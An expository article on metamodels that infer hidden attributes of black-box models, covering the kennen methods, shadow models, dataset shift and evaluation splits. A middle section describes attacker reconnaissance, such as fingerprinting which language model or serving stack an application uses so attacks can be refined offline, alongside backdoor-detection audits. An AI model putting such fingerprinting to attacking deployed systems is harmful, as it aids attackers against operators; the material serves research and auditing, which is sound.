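# How metamodels generalise to black-box models unlike those they were trained on

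## Metamodels, black boxes and training populations

A metamodel is a machine-learning model that takes other models as input and infers something their owners have not disclosed, such as what kind of network a model is, which data it was trained on, or whether an attacker has planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger). Metamodels often have only a model's outputs to work from, because the model is a black box. Outsiders can query a black box but cannot see its architecture, weights or training data. Many commercial models are black boxes because customers can reach them only through an interface that takes a query and returns an output. The property to infer is called an attribute, and the black box being examined is called the target model.

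A metamodel learns from example models whose attributes its maker already knows. These models are drawn from a training population, a distribution the maker defines by choosing which architectures, training procedures and datasets to include. The target model's owner makes these choices independently, so the target may not resemble the population. Metamodels can be surprisingly accurate when it does, but their usefulness against real systems depends largely on how much of that accuracy remains when it does not.

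### Models as training examples

In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns to recognise handwritten digits from thousands of images, each labelled with the correct digit. Training adjusts the program's parameters until its predictions match the labels, and the program can then classify new images. A metamodel is trained in the same way, but each example is a whole trained network instead of an image, and the label is an attribute of that network, such as "trained with the Adam optimiser".

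A classifier needs numerical input, which has to come from the black box's behaviour because nothing else about it can be observed. The maker first gathers or trains a set of models with known attributes, called the meta-training set. The maker sends every model in the set the same queries in the same order and joins each model's answers into one long vector. A standard learning algorithm then trains a classifier to predict attributes from these vectors. To examine a target model, the maker sends it the same queries and runs the resulting vector through the classifier.

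Suppose the models are digit classifiers and the queries are 100 images. For each image a model returns ten probabilities, one per digit, so 100 queries yield 1,000 numbers. A meta-training set of 5,000 models becomes a table with 5,000 rows and 1,000 columns, plus a column of labels for each attribute. The queries must be in the same order for every model so that each column means the same thing in every row. Column 437, for example, always holds the probability of a 6 on the forty-fourth image. The metamodel learns from differences between the models' outputs. For example, two networks can both classify a smudged 4 correctly but assign different probabilities to a 9.

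Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) state the task formally in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. The maker observes pairs of models and labels, (f₁, y₁) to (fₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from one joint distribution, and must predict the label of a further model, fₙ₊₁. The error they analyse is the probability of a wrong label when the new model comes from that same distribution, so their guarantees cover only targets from the training population.

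### A population of 11,282 digit classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, set out the reference version of the query-based method. A metamodel needs thousands of trained networks, so Oh and colleagues chose MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, on which a network takes about five minutes to train.

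All of Oh and colleagues' networks have a few convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, then a few fully connected layers and a final layer that produces the ten digit scores. The networks vary in twelve attributes, of which eight concern the architecture, two the optimisation procedure and two the training data. The options that the team controlled directly allow 18,144 combinations, and 1,000 possible random seeds for each bring the total to over 18 million distinct networks. The team trained 10,000 of these, which took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor.

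They then discarded every network with a validation accuracy below 98% so that the collection would resemble classifiers people actually use, leaving 8,582 networks. They also added ensembles, each of which pools several networks that differ only in their random seed, bringing the total to 11,282. For the basic test, they randomly assigned 5,000 models to the meta-training set and used 1,000 others as black boxes. The training and test models therefore came from the same distribution, which is called a random split.

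Ten thousand networks cannot cover all 18,144 combinations of attribute values, so even the random split tests the metamodel on combinations absent from its training, but not on unfamiliar values, such as a fifth kind of activation function. The population also excludes digit classifiers below the accuracy threshold. Oh and colleagues checked that the metamodel could not simply use a network's accuracy as a cue. Mean accuracy hardly differs between most attribute values, although networks trained on all the data average 98.9% and those trained on a quarter of it average 98.5%.

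The paper does not describe a rule that keeps an ensemble and its member networks on the same side of the random split, so some test models may share components with training models. If so, the in-distribution scores are slightly inflated.

### kennen-o, kennen-i and kennen-io

Oh and colleagues built three metamodels and named the family kennen, German for "to know".

kennen-o works on outputs. It takes a fixed random set of images from MNIST's validation data, sends them to every model, and trains a reader on the answers. The reader is a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and twelve parallel output layers, so one pass gives a prediction for all twelve attributes. Its training objective is

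$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{F}}\;\sum_{a=1}^{12}\mathcal{L}\bigl(m_{\theta}^{a}\bigl(f(x^{1}),\dots,f(x^{n})\bigr),\;y^{a}\bigr)$$

𝓕 is the training population and f is a model from it. The n queries are x¹ to xⁿ, and the model's outputs are f(x¹) to f(xⁿ). The reader m, with parameters θ, uses those outputs to predict attribute a, whose true value is yᵃ. The loss 𝓛 is cross-entropy, which grows as the reader assigns less probability to the true value. Averaging over the entire population is impossible, so training averages over the 5,000 models in the meta-training set. The choice of query images had little effect on accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across random sets, even with few queries.

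kennen-i has no reader at all. It searches for a single image that makes a digit classifier's own output reveal the attribute. Take max pooling, an optional layer that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The maker lets the digit 1 stand for "has max pooling" and 0 for "has none", starts from an ordinary image, and adjusts its pixels until networks with the layer tend to output 1 and networks without it tend to output 0:

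$$\min_{x\,:\,\text{image}}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{F}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(x),\,y^{a}\right)\right]$$

The procedure reverses ordinary classifier training by keeping the weights fixed, changing the image, and averaging the loss over models instead of images. To infer the attribute, the image's maker sends the finished image to the target and reads off the predicted digit. Each image works for only one attribute, which can have at most ten values because there are only ten digits to encode them. Working out how to change each pixel also requires gradients through the meta-training models, though not through the target. The image looks unnatural, so the target's owner might notice it, whereas kennen-o sends only normal images of digits.

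kennen-io combines the two. It keeps the reader and optimises the queries as well:

$$\min_{x^{1},\dots,x^{n}\,:\,\text{images}}\;\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{F}}\;\sum_{a=1}^{12}\mathcal{L}\bigl(m_{\theta}^{a}\bigl(f(x^{1}),\dots,f(x^{n})\bigr),\;y^{a}\bigr)$$

Kennen-io first trains as plain kennen-o for 200 passes over the data. For another 200 passes, it alternates every 50 passes between improving the query images and improving the classifier that reads the model outputs. It handles many queries and all twelve attributes together, but like kennen-i, it needs gradients and its images are conspicuous.

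All three objectives contain the same expectation over f ∼ 𝓕. None of them rewards a correct prediction about a model outside the population, and in kennen-i and kennen-io even the queries are fitted to it. Whatever a metamodel gets right about an unlike target is a by-product. (There is some: when Oh and colleagues deliberately withheld attribute values from training, both kennen-o and kennen-io stayed well above chance.)

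### Accuracy inside the population

The table gives the random-split results for 100 queries when the target returns full probabilities. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, balanced so that common and rare values of an attribute count equally.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
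| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | eight size classes | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
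| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| Portion of training data | seven portions | 14.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| **Average** | | **34.9** | **73.4** | **80.1** |

The baselines for measuring any loss on less familiar targets are the average accuracies of 73.4% for kennen-o and 80.1% for kennen-io. Chance alone gives 34.9%, so kennen-o can lose 38.5 points and kennen-io 45.2 before they become worthless. Accuracy also varies widely between attributes. Kennen-o detects dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, in about 95% of cases because it leaves a clear trace in the outputs, but it is barely better than a coin toss at telling an ensemble from a single network. Perhaps the most striking result is that 90% of predictions about the portion of training data are right, even though all seven portions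 come from the same dataset and look alike to a human.

Both metamodels confuse networks with two and three convolutional layers more often than networks with two and four, and they similarly confuse neighbouring values of batch size and parameter count. Oh and colleagues took this as a sign that the metamodels detect graded information about depth or size in the outputs, and not merely accidental markers.

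These results depend on how much information the target returns. When it returns only a ranking of the ten digits without probabilities, kennen-o's average falls modestly, to 69.7%. With only the top label, the average falls to 39.5%, less than five points above chance. Much of that drop is due to the population of networks. A network that is right nearly 99% of the time errs on only one or two of 100 images, so almost every network returns almost the same 100 labels. Returning only the least likely digit gives 54.4%, because no training objective forces networks to agree on it. Most of the loss from using only the top label is recovered when the target also returns the second most likely digit.

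kennen-i gets round this limit with a better question. From one crafted image and one returned label it averages 52.7%, well above what kennen-o extracts from 100 top labels. It does best on max pooling (94.8%) and filter size (88.5%), both of which concern how a network handles space in an image, and it is actually worse than chance on ensembles.

The accuracy of kennen-o levelled off at about 500 queries, but it was still rising at 5,000 meta-training models, the most that Oh and colleagues tried, so more models would have helped. Training more small digit classifiers takes only computing time, but training that many large image classifiers was not feasible in 2017. For their second experiment, the team therefore used 19 publicly available networks from five architecture families, all trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With one network per family held out as the target,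 kennen-o identified the right family 90.4% of the time using 100 queries, against 20% by chance. Because the training set included other networks from the same families, the result shows that kennen-o can recognise new members of families it has already seen.

### Earlier metamodels and shadow models

The idea of training a classifier on classifiers is older. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013, journal version 2015), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues used it to uncover facts about a model's training set. They trained many classifiers on datasets with and without some property, encoded each classifier as a list of its internal parameters, and fitted a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. In one experiment, the models were speech recognisers and the property was that every training speaker had an Indian accent. After the team restricted the data to the five most informative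 speech sounds, the tree classified 306 of 314 test entries correctly.

The method of Ateniese and colleagues differs from a metamodel only in the access it requires. They assumed that the attacker has the complete classifier and knows which learning algorithm produced it. They argued that this was reasonable because vendors shipped such classifiers inside their software. The assumption fails for a model that stays on its owner's server.

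Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced black-box access in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They asked whether a particular record, such as a hospital stay, had been in a target's training data. Since an attacker cannot look this up, they trained shadow models, which imitate the target but use training data the attacker chose. They queried each shadow model with records from inside and outside its training set, labelled the answers "in" or "out", and trained an attack model to separate them. Each label applies to a pair of model and record, whereas in kennen it applies to the model alone, but both methods train a classifier on known models and then apply it to an unknown one. Against models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on shopping records, the attack reached median accuracies of 94% and 74%, with 50% as the baseline.

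Shokri and colleagues stated that the attacker must train shadow models in a similar way to the target and on similarly distributed data. Cloud services made it easy to match the training method, since an attacker who did not know what algorithm Google used could have Google train the shadow models too. *ML-Leaks (2018)*, a later study of the same attack, first assumed that the attacker had data from the target's distribution and used the same algorithm and hyperparameters, then relaxed those assumptions.

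Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, identified a common method in these three lines of work and called it meta neural analysis. They also applied it to defence, using shadow models with and without backdoors. A shadow model in this broader sense is any model that an attacker or auditor trains to imitate the target, so that the shadow model's properties are known.

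### Attackers, auditors and the guessed population

An attacker wants the hidden attribute because it makes the next step easier. Oh and colleagues showed this with adversarial examples, images with nearly invisible changes that cause misclassification. Such images transfer better within an architecture family than between families. Perturbations designed against several families at once fooled an unknown ImageNet classifier 82.2% of the time. When the attacker first used kennen-o to predict the family and then concentrated on it, the rate rose to 85.7%, close to the 86.2% achieved when the attacker knew the family. The gain is only 3.5 percentage points, but it requires little beyond the queries.

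The same reconnaissance can be more useful to an attacker when the target is a language model. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a classifier that identifies which of 42 language-model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. An attacker who learns that the model is openly available can download a copy and perfect the attack on it without the operator seeing. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the software and hardware that run the model. Their design is close to that of kennen-o. They turn the answers to fixed prompts into scores, join the scores into one vector, and train a separate classifier for each component. An attacker who knows which software serves the model can target its published security flaws.

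Auditors run the same procedure for the opposite reason. A customer could use Wimbauer and colleagues' method to check that a provider supplies the processor it charges for. Xu and colleagues envisaged the operator of an online model store screening uploads for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme on backdoor detection that the United States intelligence community's research agency ran for several years. Some of the programme's detectors inspected weights and needed no queries, but they too worked best when a reference set of models was available. Helm and colleagues tested whether a model's answers reveal sensitive training data, using 100 fine-tuned copies of one small language model, half of which had trained on questions about politics and government.

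Some auditing tools don't need a trained metamodel. *Forty Questions (2026)* identifies language models from their one-word answers by counting how often each known model gives each answer. This method picks the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, but it still needs answers from all 94 beforehand.

Attackers and auditors have to choose a training population before they know what kind of model they are facing. The attribute they want to infer is hidden, so they cannot use the target as a labelled example. The examples must come from models that somebody else built or that the investigator trained based on a guess about the target. Wimbauer and colleagues say that the candidate components "must be enumerated in advance", because the attacker has to assemble a working reference system for every combination. They built 30 such systems from open-source parts, but concede that nobody outside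 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could do the same for those companies' proprietary systems.

Whoever trains a metamodel must also guess what data the target was trained on. *DREAM (2023)*, a later method for inferring attributes, criticises kennen for training its example models on the same dataset as the target, which an outsider can seldom obtain. Auditors looking for backdoors must also guess what an opponent chose, and the opponent had good reason to choose something unexpected. Xu and colleagues responded by sampling their shadow models from a broad range of attacks, which covers more possibilities but still relies on a guess about which attacks to include.

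A metamodel's guess alone also doesn't show whether it is right. If the target uses an activation function other than the four that kennen-o's reader has outputs for, the reader will still pick one of those four.

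## Ways in which a target can differ from the training models

A target may use an activation function that none of the training models used, but it can also differ from them in other ways. What the metamodel has learned still holds under some of these differences, but others reverse it, so that outputs that indicated dropout among the training models indicate its absence in the target.

Let z be a model's answers to the queries, joined into one vector, and let a be the attribute. The training population has a joint distribution p(z, a). The models an investigator faces follow another distribution, q(z, a), and the target is a single draw from it.

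### Four kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call any difference between p and q dataset shift, a name they took from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009). The kinds of dataset shift differ in which part of the joint distribution changes, and there are two ways to split it into parts:

$$p(z,a)=p(a\mid z)\,p(z)=p(z\mid a)\,p(a)$$

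Here p(z) is how often each set of answers occurs, and p(a|z), which a metamodel is trained to estimate, is the probability of each attribute value given a set of answers. In the other factorisation, p(a) is how common each attribute value is, and p(z|a) is how often models with that value give each set of answers.

Covariate shift is a change in p(z) that leaves p(a|z) unchanged. Some answers are more common among targets than among training models, but a given answer still implies the same probabilities for a. A metamodel that had learned p(a|z) perfectly would need no correction. Real metamodels learn it best for answers that were common in training, so they can lose accuracy if the targets mostly give answers that were rare.

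In label shift, p(a) changes and p(z|a) does not. Perhaps half the training networks use dropout and nine in ten targets do, but networks with dropout behave the same way in both groups. What the answers imply does change, because dropout is now the better guess in a doubtful case. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can work out the correction without training a single new model:

$$q(a\mid z)\;\propto\;p(a\mid z)\,\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

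The relation has changed if p(a|z) differs between the two populations for some reason other than a change in the frequencies of a. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift, but only when the other factor stays fixed. They also list the case in which both factors change, which they considered impossible to solve.

The fourth kind is missing support. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur under it, and it is missing where q allows answers or attribute values to which p gives no probability. There, p(a|z) is undefined and the metamodel's output is extrapolation. Selection rules can create such gaps. For example, Oh and colleagues set an accuracy threshold for their digit classifiers, so no training model resembles a target whose accuracy is below it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same situation in credit scoring, where a lender never sees how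 rejected applicants would have repaid, and note that the usual corrections are problematic when the chance of selection is zero.

These definitions partly depend on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In fraud detection, the inputs cause the label, because a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, the label causes the inputs, because the disease causes the symptoms. Metamodels resemble diagnosis, since the label, such as whether a network was trained with dropout, affects the network's answers, which are the metamodel's inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the label, so under their definition it cannot occur with metamodels.

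The more common definition requires only that p(a|z) stay the same. A metamodel can meet that condition, mainly when the answers z reveal the attribute a almost unambiguously. If each possible z occurs with only one value of a, the mix of networks can change freely within the known range without changing p(a|z).

### One name for all four

Much of the literature defines covariate shift more loosely than this. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions and found that they conflict. Several require p(a|z) to stay the same, whereas Cieslak and Chawla (2009) define covariate shift as a change in it. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2007) give two definitions in one paper. One allows the training and test distributions to differ arbitrarily, which covers all four kinds, and the other fixes p(a|z). None of the quoted definitions requires that the test inputs could have occurred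 in training, so missing support counts as covariate shift too.

The metamodel papers use terms for distribution shift in their own ways. Oh and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a problem that arises during training. Each time kennen-io alters its query images, every model's answers change, so the classifier receives inputs it was not fitted to. They start from a trained kennen-o to keep training stable. *DREAM* describes the problem of unknown training data as out-of-distribution generalisation, a term that covers any kind of difference between p and q.

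The distinction between these terms matters because no single remedy works for every kind of shift. Importance weighting, which counts a training model more heavily when its answers resemble those of the targets, suits covariate shift because the label on every training model still applies. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives a guarantee for this method, assuming that p(a|z) is equal in both populations. Under label shift, adjusting the metamodel's output probabilities to the new label frequencies is enough. When the relation between answers and labels has changed, the old labels are misleading for the answers that the targets give, so weighting those training models more heavily does harm. The investigator then needs labelled models of the new kind, or a transformation that restores the old relation. Importance weighting also fails when support is missing,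 because no training models give answers like those of the targets.

An investigator cannot determine from unlabelled targets alone which kind of shift has occurred. With enough targets they could learn q(z), but Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions of features and labels share the same feature distribution, so the investigator has to make a further assumption. Tasche notes that causal reasoning usually leads people to choose either label shift or covariate shift. For metamodels it favours label shift, which assumes that networks with dropout respond in the same way in both populations. That assumption fails when the targets also differ from the training models in depth.

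### Dropout and entropy: an invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a metamodel uses only the mean entropy of a target's outputs to predict whether the target has dropout. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it is zero when all the probability goes to one answer. Among shallow networks, mean entropy averages 0.10 without dropout and 0.20 with it. The two groups are equally large, and mean entropy in each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The natural threshold, 0.15, is 2.5 standard deviations from either average, so the metamodel is right 99.4% of the time.

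Label shift has little effect on this metamodel. If nine in ten targets use dropout, the metamodel is still right 99.4% of the time with the old threshold, and moving the threshold to 0.141 raises accuracy to 99.7%.

Suppose that the targets are deep networks and that depth adds 0.08 to entropy whether or not a network uses dropout. The average entropy becomes 0.18 without dropout and 0.28 with it. Nearly all networks with dropout still exceed the 0.15 threshold, so the metamodel labels them correctly. But nearly all networks without dropout now exceed it too, so the metamodel labels only 6.7% of them correctly. Overall accuracy falls to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

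The odds are about 22,000 to 1 that a shallow network with an entropy of 0.19 uses dropout, and the same that a deep network with that entropy does not. Importance weighting cannot correct for this change in the relation between entropy and dropout. To match the targets, it would give more weight to shallow training networks with entropies near 0.18. Nearly all of these use dropout, so the weighted training set would support the wrong answer even more strongly.

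The training data also lacks support for some targets, but this gap causes no errors here. Deep networks with dropout have entropies around 0.28, and a meta-training set of 5,000 shallow networks would on average contain fewer than one value that high. The metamodel happens to extrapolate correctly to these networks. Its mistakes are on the deep networks without dropout, whose entropies look ordinary. A check for unusual outputs would therefore flag the half of the targets that the metamodel gets right.

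Training on both depths helps somewhat. The best single threshold for an equal mixture is 0.19, which gives about 85% accuracy on each depth. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on shallow networks and rises by 31 on deep ones. Subtracting a known baseline for each depth works better. With 0.10 subtracted from the entropy of every shallow network, 0.18 from that of every deep one, and a threshold of 0.05, accuracy returns to 99.4% on both.

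To apply the correction, the investigator has to know the target's depth, which the black box also hides. If other answers reveal the depth, a metamodel trained on both depths can learn the correction by itself. The kind of shift depends on the queries as well as on the models. Suppose the metamodel is trained only on shallow networks. With the current queries, a deep target's answers correspond to different labels than they did in training. If z also contained a second number that clearly indicated depth, every deep target would instead fall outside the training support, even though the networks were the same.

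### Five kinds of unfamiliar target

An investigator usually thinks about how a target was built, and less about how p(z) or p(a|z) has moved. To connect the two, let c stand for all the properties of a model other than a. The answers that networks with a given attribute value produce are then an average over everything else about them:

$$p(z\mid a)=\sum_{c}p(z\mid a,c)\,p(c\mid a)$$

A change in c can therefore alter p(z|a) even if nobody cares about c.

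The mildest of the five cases is a new combination of known values. Every value in the target occurs somewhere in the training population, but never all of them together. If each attribute affects the answers independently of the others, the metamodel can infer each one separately, and the shift is at worst a covariate shift. If the attributes interact, p(a|z) can change. The random-split scores of Oh and colleagues already include this difficulty. But the attribute values in their networks are combined almost at random, and a collection in which certain values always occur together would be a harder test.

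The second case is a new value of an attribute that is not being predicted, as when a metamodel trained on shallow networks has to detect dropout in a deep one. The correct prediction is still among the metamodel's options, but whether the metamodel chooses it depends on how the new value changes the target's outputs. The entropy example shows that a uniform increase in entropy can be enough to ruin the result. However, the metamodels of Oh and colleagues stayed well above chance on targets of this kind.

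In the third case, the new value belongs to the attribute being predicted, as with the unlisted activation function. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot predict this value correctly, and neither weighting nor adding training models with the old values can help. Oh and colleagues therefore leave an attribute out of the average whenever its test values have no training examples. If the attribute is ordered, such as the number of layers, a metamodel that predicts it as a quantity could output a number above its training range, but that number might not be correct.

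The way the investigator phrases the question can determine whether a target belongs to the second or the third case. For example, an attacker may have planted a backdoor in the target by an unfamiliar method. If the attribute is "backdoor or no backdoor", the method is one of the other properties in c and a correct answer is available, but there is none if the attribute is the method itself.

The fourth case is new training data. The target has a familiar architecture, but its owner trained it on data unlike the investigator's. *DREAM* notes that models with the same architecture usually give different output distributions when their training data differ. In a preliminary test in that paper, a kennen metamodel trained on cartoon classifiers was about 80% accurate on other cartoon classifiers, but about 40% accurate, close to guessing, on classifiers of photographs or sketches. Either a changed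 relation or missing support could explain a score that low, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The entropy example describes one plausible mechanism, since harder images would make every network less certain, with or without dropout.

The target's data can also differ so much that its output vector z is no longer comparable with those of the training models. A hundred queries yield 1,000 numbers from a digit classifier with ten classes, but 700 from the seven-class image models in *DREAM*. A metamodel built for one length cannot accept the other, and even vectors of equal length are hardly comparable if their columns refer to different classes. *DREAM* avoids this problem by assuming that the investigator knows which classes the target can return and can collect data with overlapping classes.

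The last case is a wholly new model family, which brings several of these problems at once. The answers may lie outside the support, and if the investigator wants to identify the family, its name is a missing label. Some attributes may have no value, such as filter size for a decision tree. Kennen-o would still return a filter size for the tree, because Oh and colleagues designed it to accept any model whose outputs can be turned into numbers, including models that are not neural networks. Their test on large image classifiers covered only new members of known families.

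### Shortcuts and confounded attributes

Metamodels are especially likely to fail on unfamiliar models when they have learned a shortcut, which is a feature of the answers that predicts the attribute among the training models but not reliably elsewhere. Confounding is a common source of shortcuts. When two attributes vary together among the training models, a metamodel meant to detect one may instead detect the other.

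The entropy example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose every training network with dropout is deep and every one without it is shallow. The averages are now 0.28 and 0.10, so a threshold of 0.19 separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the metamodel looks even better than the one trained only on shallow networks. But the same threshold is right only 69% of the time on deep networks without dropout and shallow networks with it, even though these targets only combine known values in new ways, which is supposed to be the mildest kind of difference.

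If dropout had no effect on entropy at all, depth alone would put the training groups at 0.10 and 0.18, and a threshold of 0.14 would appear to detect dropout with 97.7% accuracy. The same threshold would be wrong 97.7% of the time on models with the reverse combinations of depth and dropout. No random split of that collection could expose the error, because depth and dropout would coincide in the test half too.

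Oh and colleagues chose most of their attribute values independently, which removes the most obvious confounding. Two of the twelve attributes are exceptions because they follow from others. The number of parameters depends on the architecture, and the amount of training data depends on which of the seven portions a network received. A metamodel could therefore predict "a quarter of the data" by recognising one of the four quarters, which would not help with a quarter of some other dataset. Discarding weak networks might also have introduced correlations, if certain pairs of values tended to fail together. Oh and colleagues report that the remaining networks cover all values of each attribute evenly, but pairs of attributes could still be correlated.

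Oh and colleagues considered whether their metamodels were relying on chance features of the collection of networks. When they plotted the networks' outputs in two dimensions, networks with tanh, dropout or RMSprop formed visible clusters, so the outputs carry information about those attributes. The metamodels also confused neighbouring values, such as two and three layers. This is reasonable evidence against reliance on arbitrary markers, but weaker evidence against confounding, because a metamodel that inferred depth from parameter count would also confuse neighbouring depths. For the large image classifiers, Oh and colleagues compared the families' layer counts, parameter counts and performance, and found wide variation within families and little separation between them. The metamodel is therefore unlikely to have identified families from accuracy alone, but it could still have used a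 training recipe shared by one family's members as a cue.

### What theory guarantees for a single target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a population other than its own. It applies to attributes with two values, such as dropout. Let 𝓗 be the set of classifiers that the investigator is willing to consider and let h be any one of them. Its error is ε_S(h) on the training population, which the theory calls the source, and ε_T(h) on the targets. With probability at least 1 − δ,

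$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

The second term on the right is the divergence, estimated from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T of m′ models each. It is based on the two classifiers in 𝓗 whose rate of disagreement differs most between the populations. The square root allows for chance variation in those samples, and d is the VC dimension of 𝓗, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two populations that any single classifier in 𝓗 can achieve.

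The bound holds because h can be wrong on the targets only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the targets exceeds their rate on the training models by at most half the divergence. On the training models, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives every term except the square root, which is there because the divergence is estimated from samples.

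For the entropy example, with thresholds as the only classifiers and unlimited samples, the source error is 0.006, half the divergence is 0.48 and λ is 0.31. The bound is therefore about 0.79, while the true error on deep networks is 0.47. The bound holds but is useless, since random guessing would have a lower error than 0.79. λ is large because even the best single threshold gets about 15% wrong at each depth.

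A small divergence does not ensure a low target error when λ is large. Two simple transformations make the deep networks' entropies match those of the shallow networks. Subtracting 0.08 from each entropy aligns them correctly. Subtracting each entropy from 0.38 also matches them perfectly, but it puts the deep networks without dropout where the shallow ones with dropout were. The divergence falls to zero, λ rises to 1, and the metamodel is wrong 99.4% of the time. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample of this general type, in which matched features and a low source error do not lead to success on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a similar warning that reducing the divergence can be insufficient when no classifier does well on both populations.

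Of these terms, only the source error is easy to estimate when the target is one unlabelled model, because the investigator can measure it on labelled models kept out of training. Estimating the divergence requires a sample of targets, and one target is a sample of one even if it answers 100 queries, because the answers form a single vector z. For simple thresholds and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone equals 9 when m′ is 1, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Bringing that term below 1 requires about 260 targets and as many training models.

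The bound covers the worst case, so a metamodel can still work when the bound guarantees nothing. Ben-David and colleagues tested the bound's qualitative predictions on Amazon product reviews. They had thousands of unlabelled reviews per product type, but acknowledged that they had far too little data for a meaningful numerical bound. They approximated the divergence by training a classifier to tell two product types apart, and found that error was higher between more distant types. This approach needs many examples from both the training and target distributions. Stronger assumptions don't always remove the need for data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. In some settings they identified, most of those samples can be unlabelled,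 but this helps little when there is only one target to sample.

λ is harder still, because estimating it takes targets with known labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. For the reviews they simply treated λ as negligible, on the grounds that words of praise are positive whatever the product. Whether dropout leaves a similarly universal mark on a network's answers is an empirical question, and answering it takes networks that differ from the training models but whose attributes somebody already knows.

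## Random and extrapolated splits

Such networks usually come from a collection whose attributes the researcher already knows. The researcher trains the metamodel on one part of the collection, treats the rest as black boxes, and checks the predictions against the true labels. The way the researcher splits the collection determines what kind of target the score applies to, so the same metamodel can do well on one split and badly on another, and both scores can be correct.

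### What each split estimates

The score on a random split estimates the metamodel's accuracy on new models from the training population, but gives little information about its accuracy on models from other populations.

Some evaluations are easier than a random split of models. *Forty Questions*, which identifies 94 language models from their one-word answers, holds out answers rather than models. It builds each model's profile from six answers to each question and tests on two others, in rotation. The reported accuracy therefore measures how often the method re-identifies models it has already profiled. It would give any new model the name of one of the 94.

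A harder test holds out a combination of values. For example, the training set might contain networks with two or three convolutional layers trained with RMSprop, and networks with four trained with SGD or Adam, while every test network has four and was trained with RMSprop. Each value appears in the training set, so the researcher can still score every attribute. This kind of split can expose confounding. A metamodel that predicts dropout from depth will fail on deep networks without dropout, if the collection contains any.

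An extrapolated split keeps a value of an attribute, called the splitting attribute, out of training. For example, if the splitting attribute is the number of convolutional layers, the metamodel might train on networks with two or three layers and be tested only on networks with four.

Leave-one-domain-out testing groups models into domains that each share a source, such as all the models trained on sketches. The researcher trains the metamodel on every domain except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each domain. The metamodel does not have to predict the domain, so every attribute counts towards the score. The average score is a fair estimate of performance on a new domain only if that domain is the same kind as those in the collection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) expresses this as an assumption that all the domains, old and new,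 come from one distribution over domains.

Leave-one-family-out testing holds out a whole family of models that share an architecture or a common ancestor. A new family usually differs in many ways, including ways that nobody recorded as attributes. This design therefore comes closest to investigating an unknown commercial model. It cannot work when the metamodel has to predict the family itself, because the held-out family would be missing from the training labels.

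### The 2018 protocol

Oh and colleagues used both random and extrapolated splits of their 11,282 digit classifiers, normally with 5,000 training models and 1,000 test models. An extrapolated split separates training models from test models by one or two attributes. When it uses two, the test models have values of both that don't appear in the training models. In one experiment, for example, the training models have two or three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected layers, while the test models have four of each. A model with two convolutional layers and four fully connected layers is in neither set.

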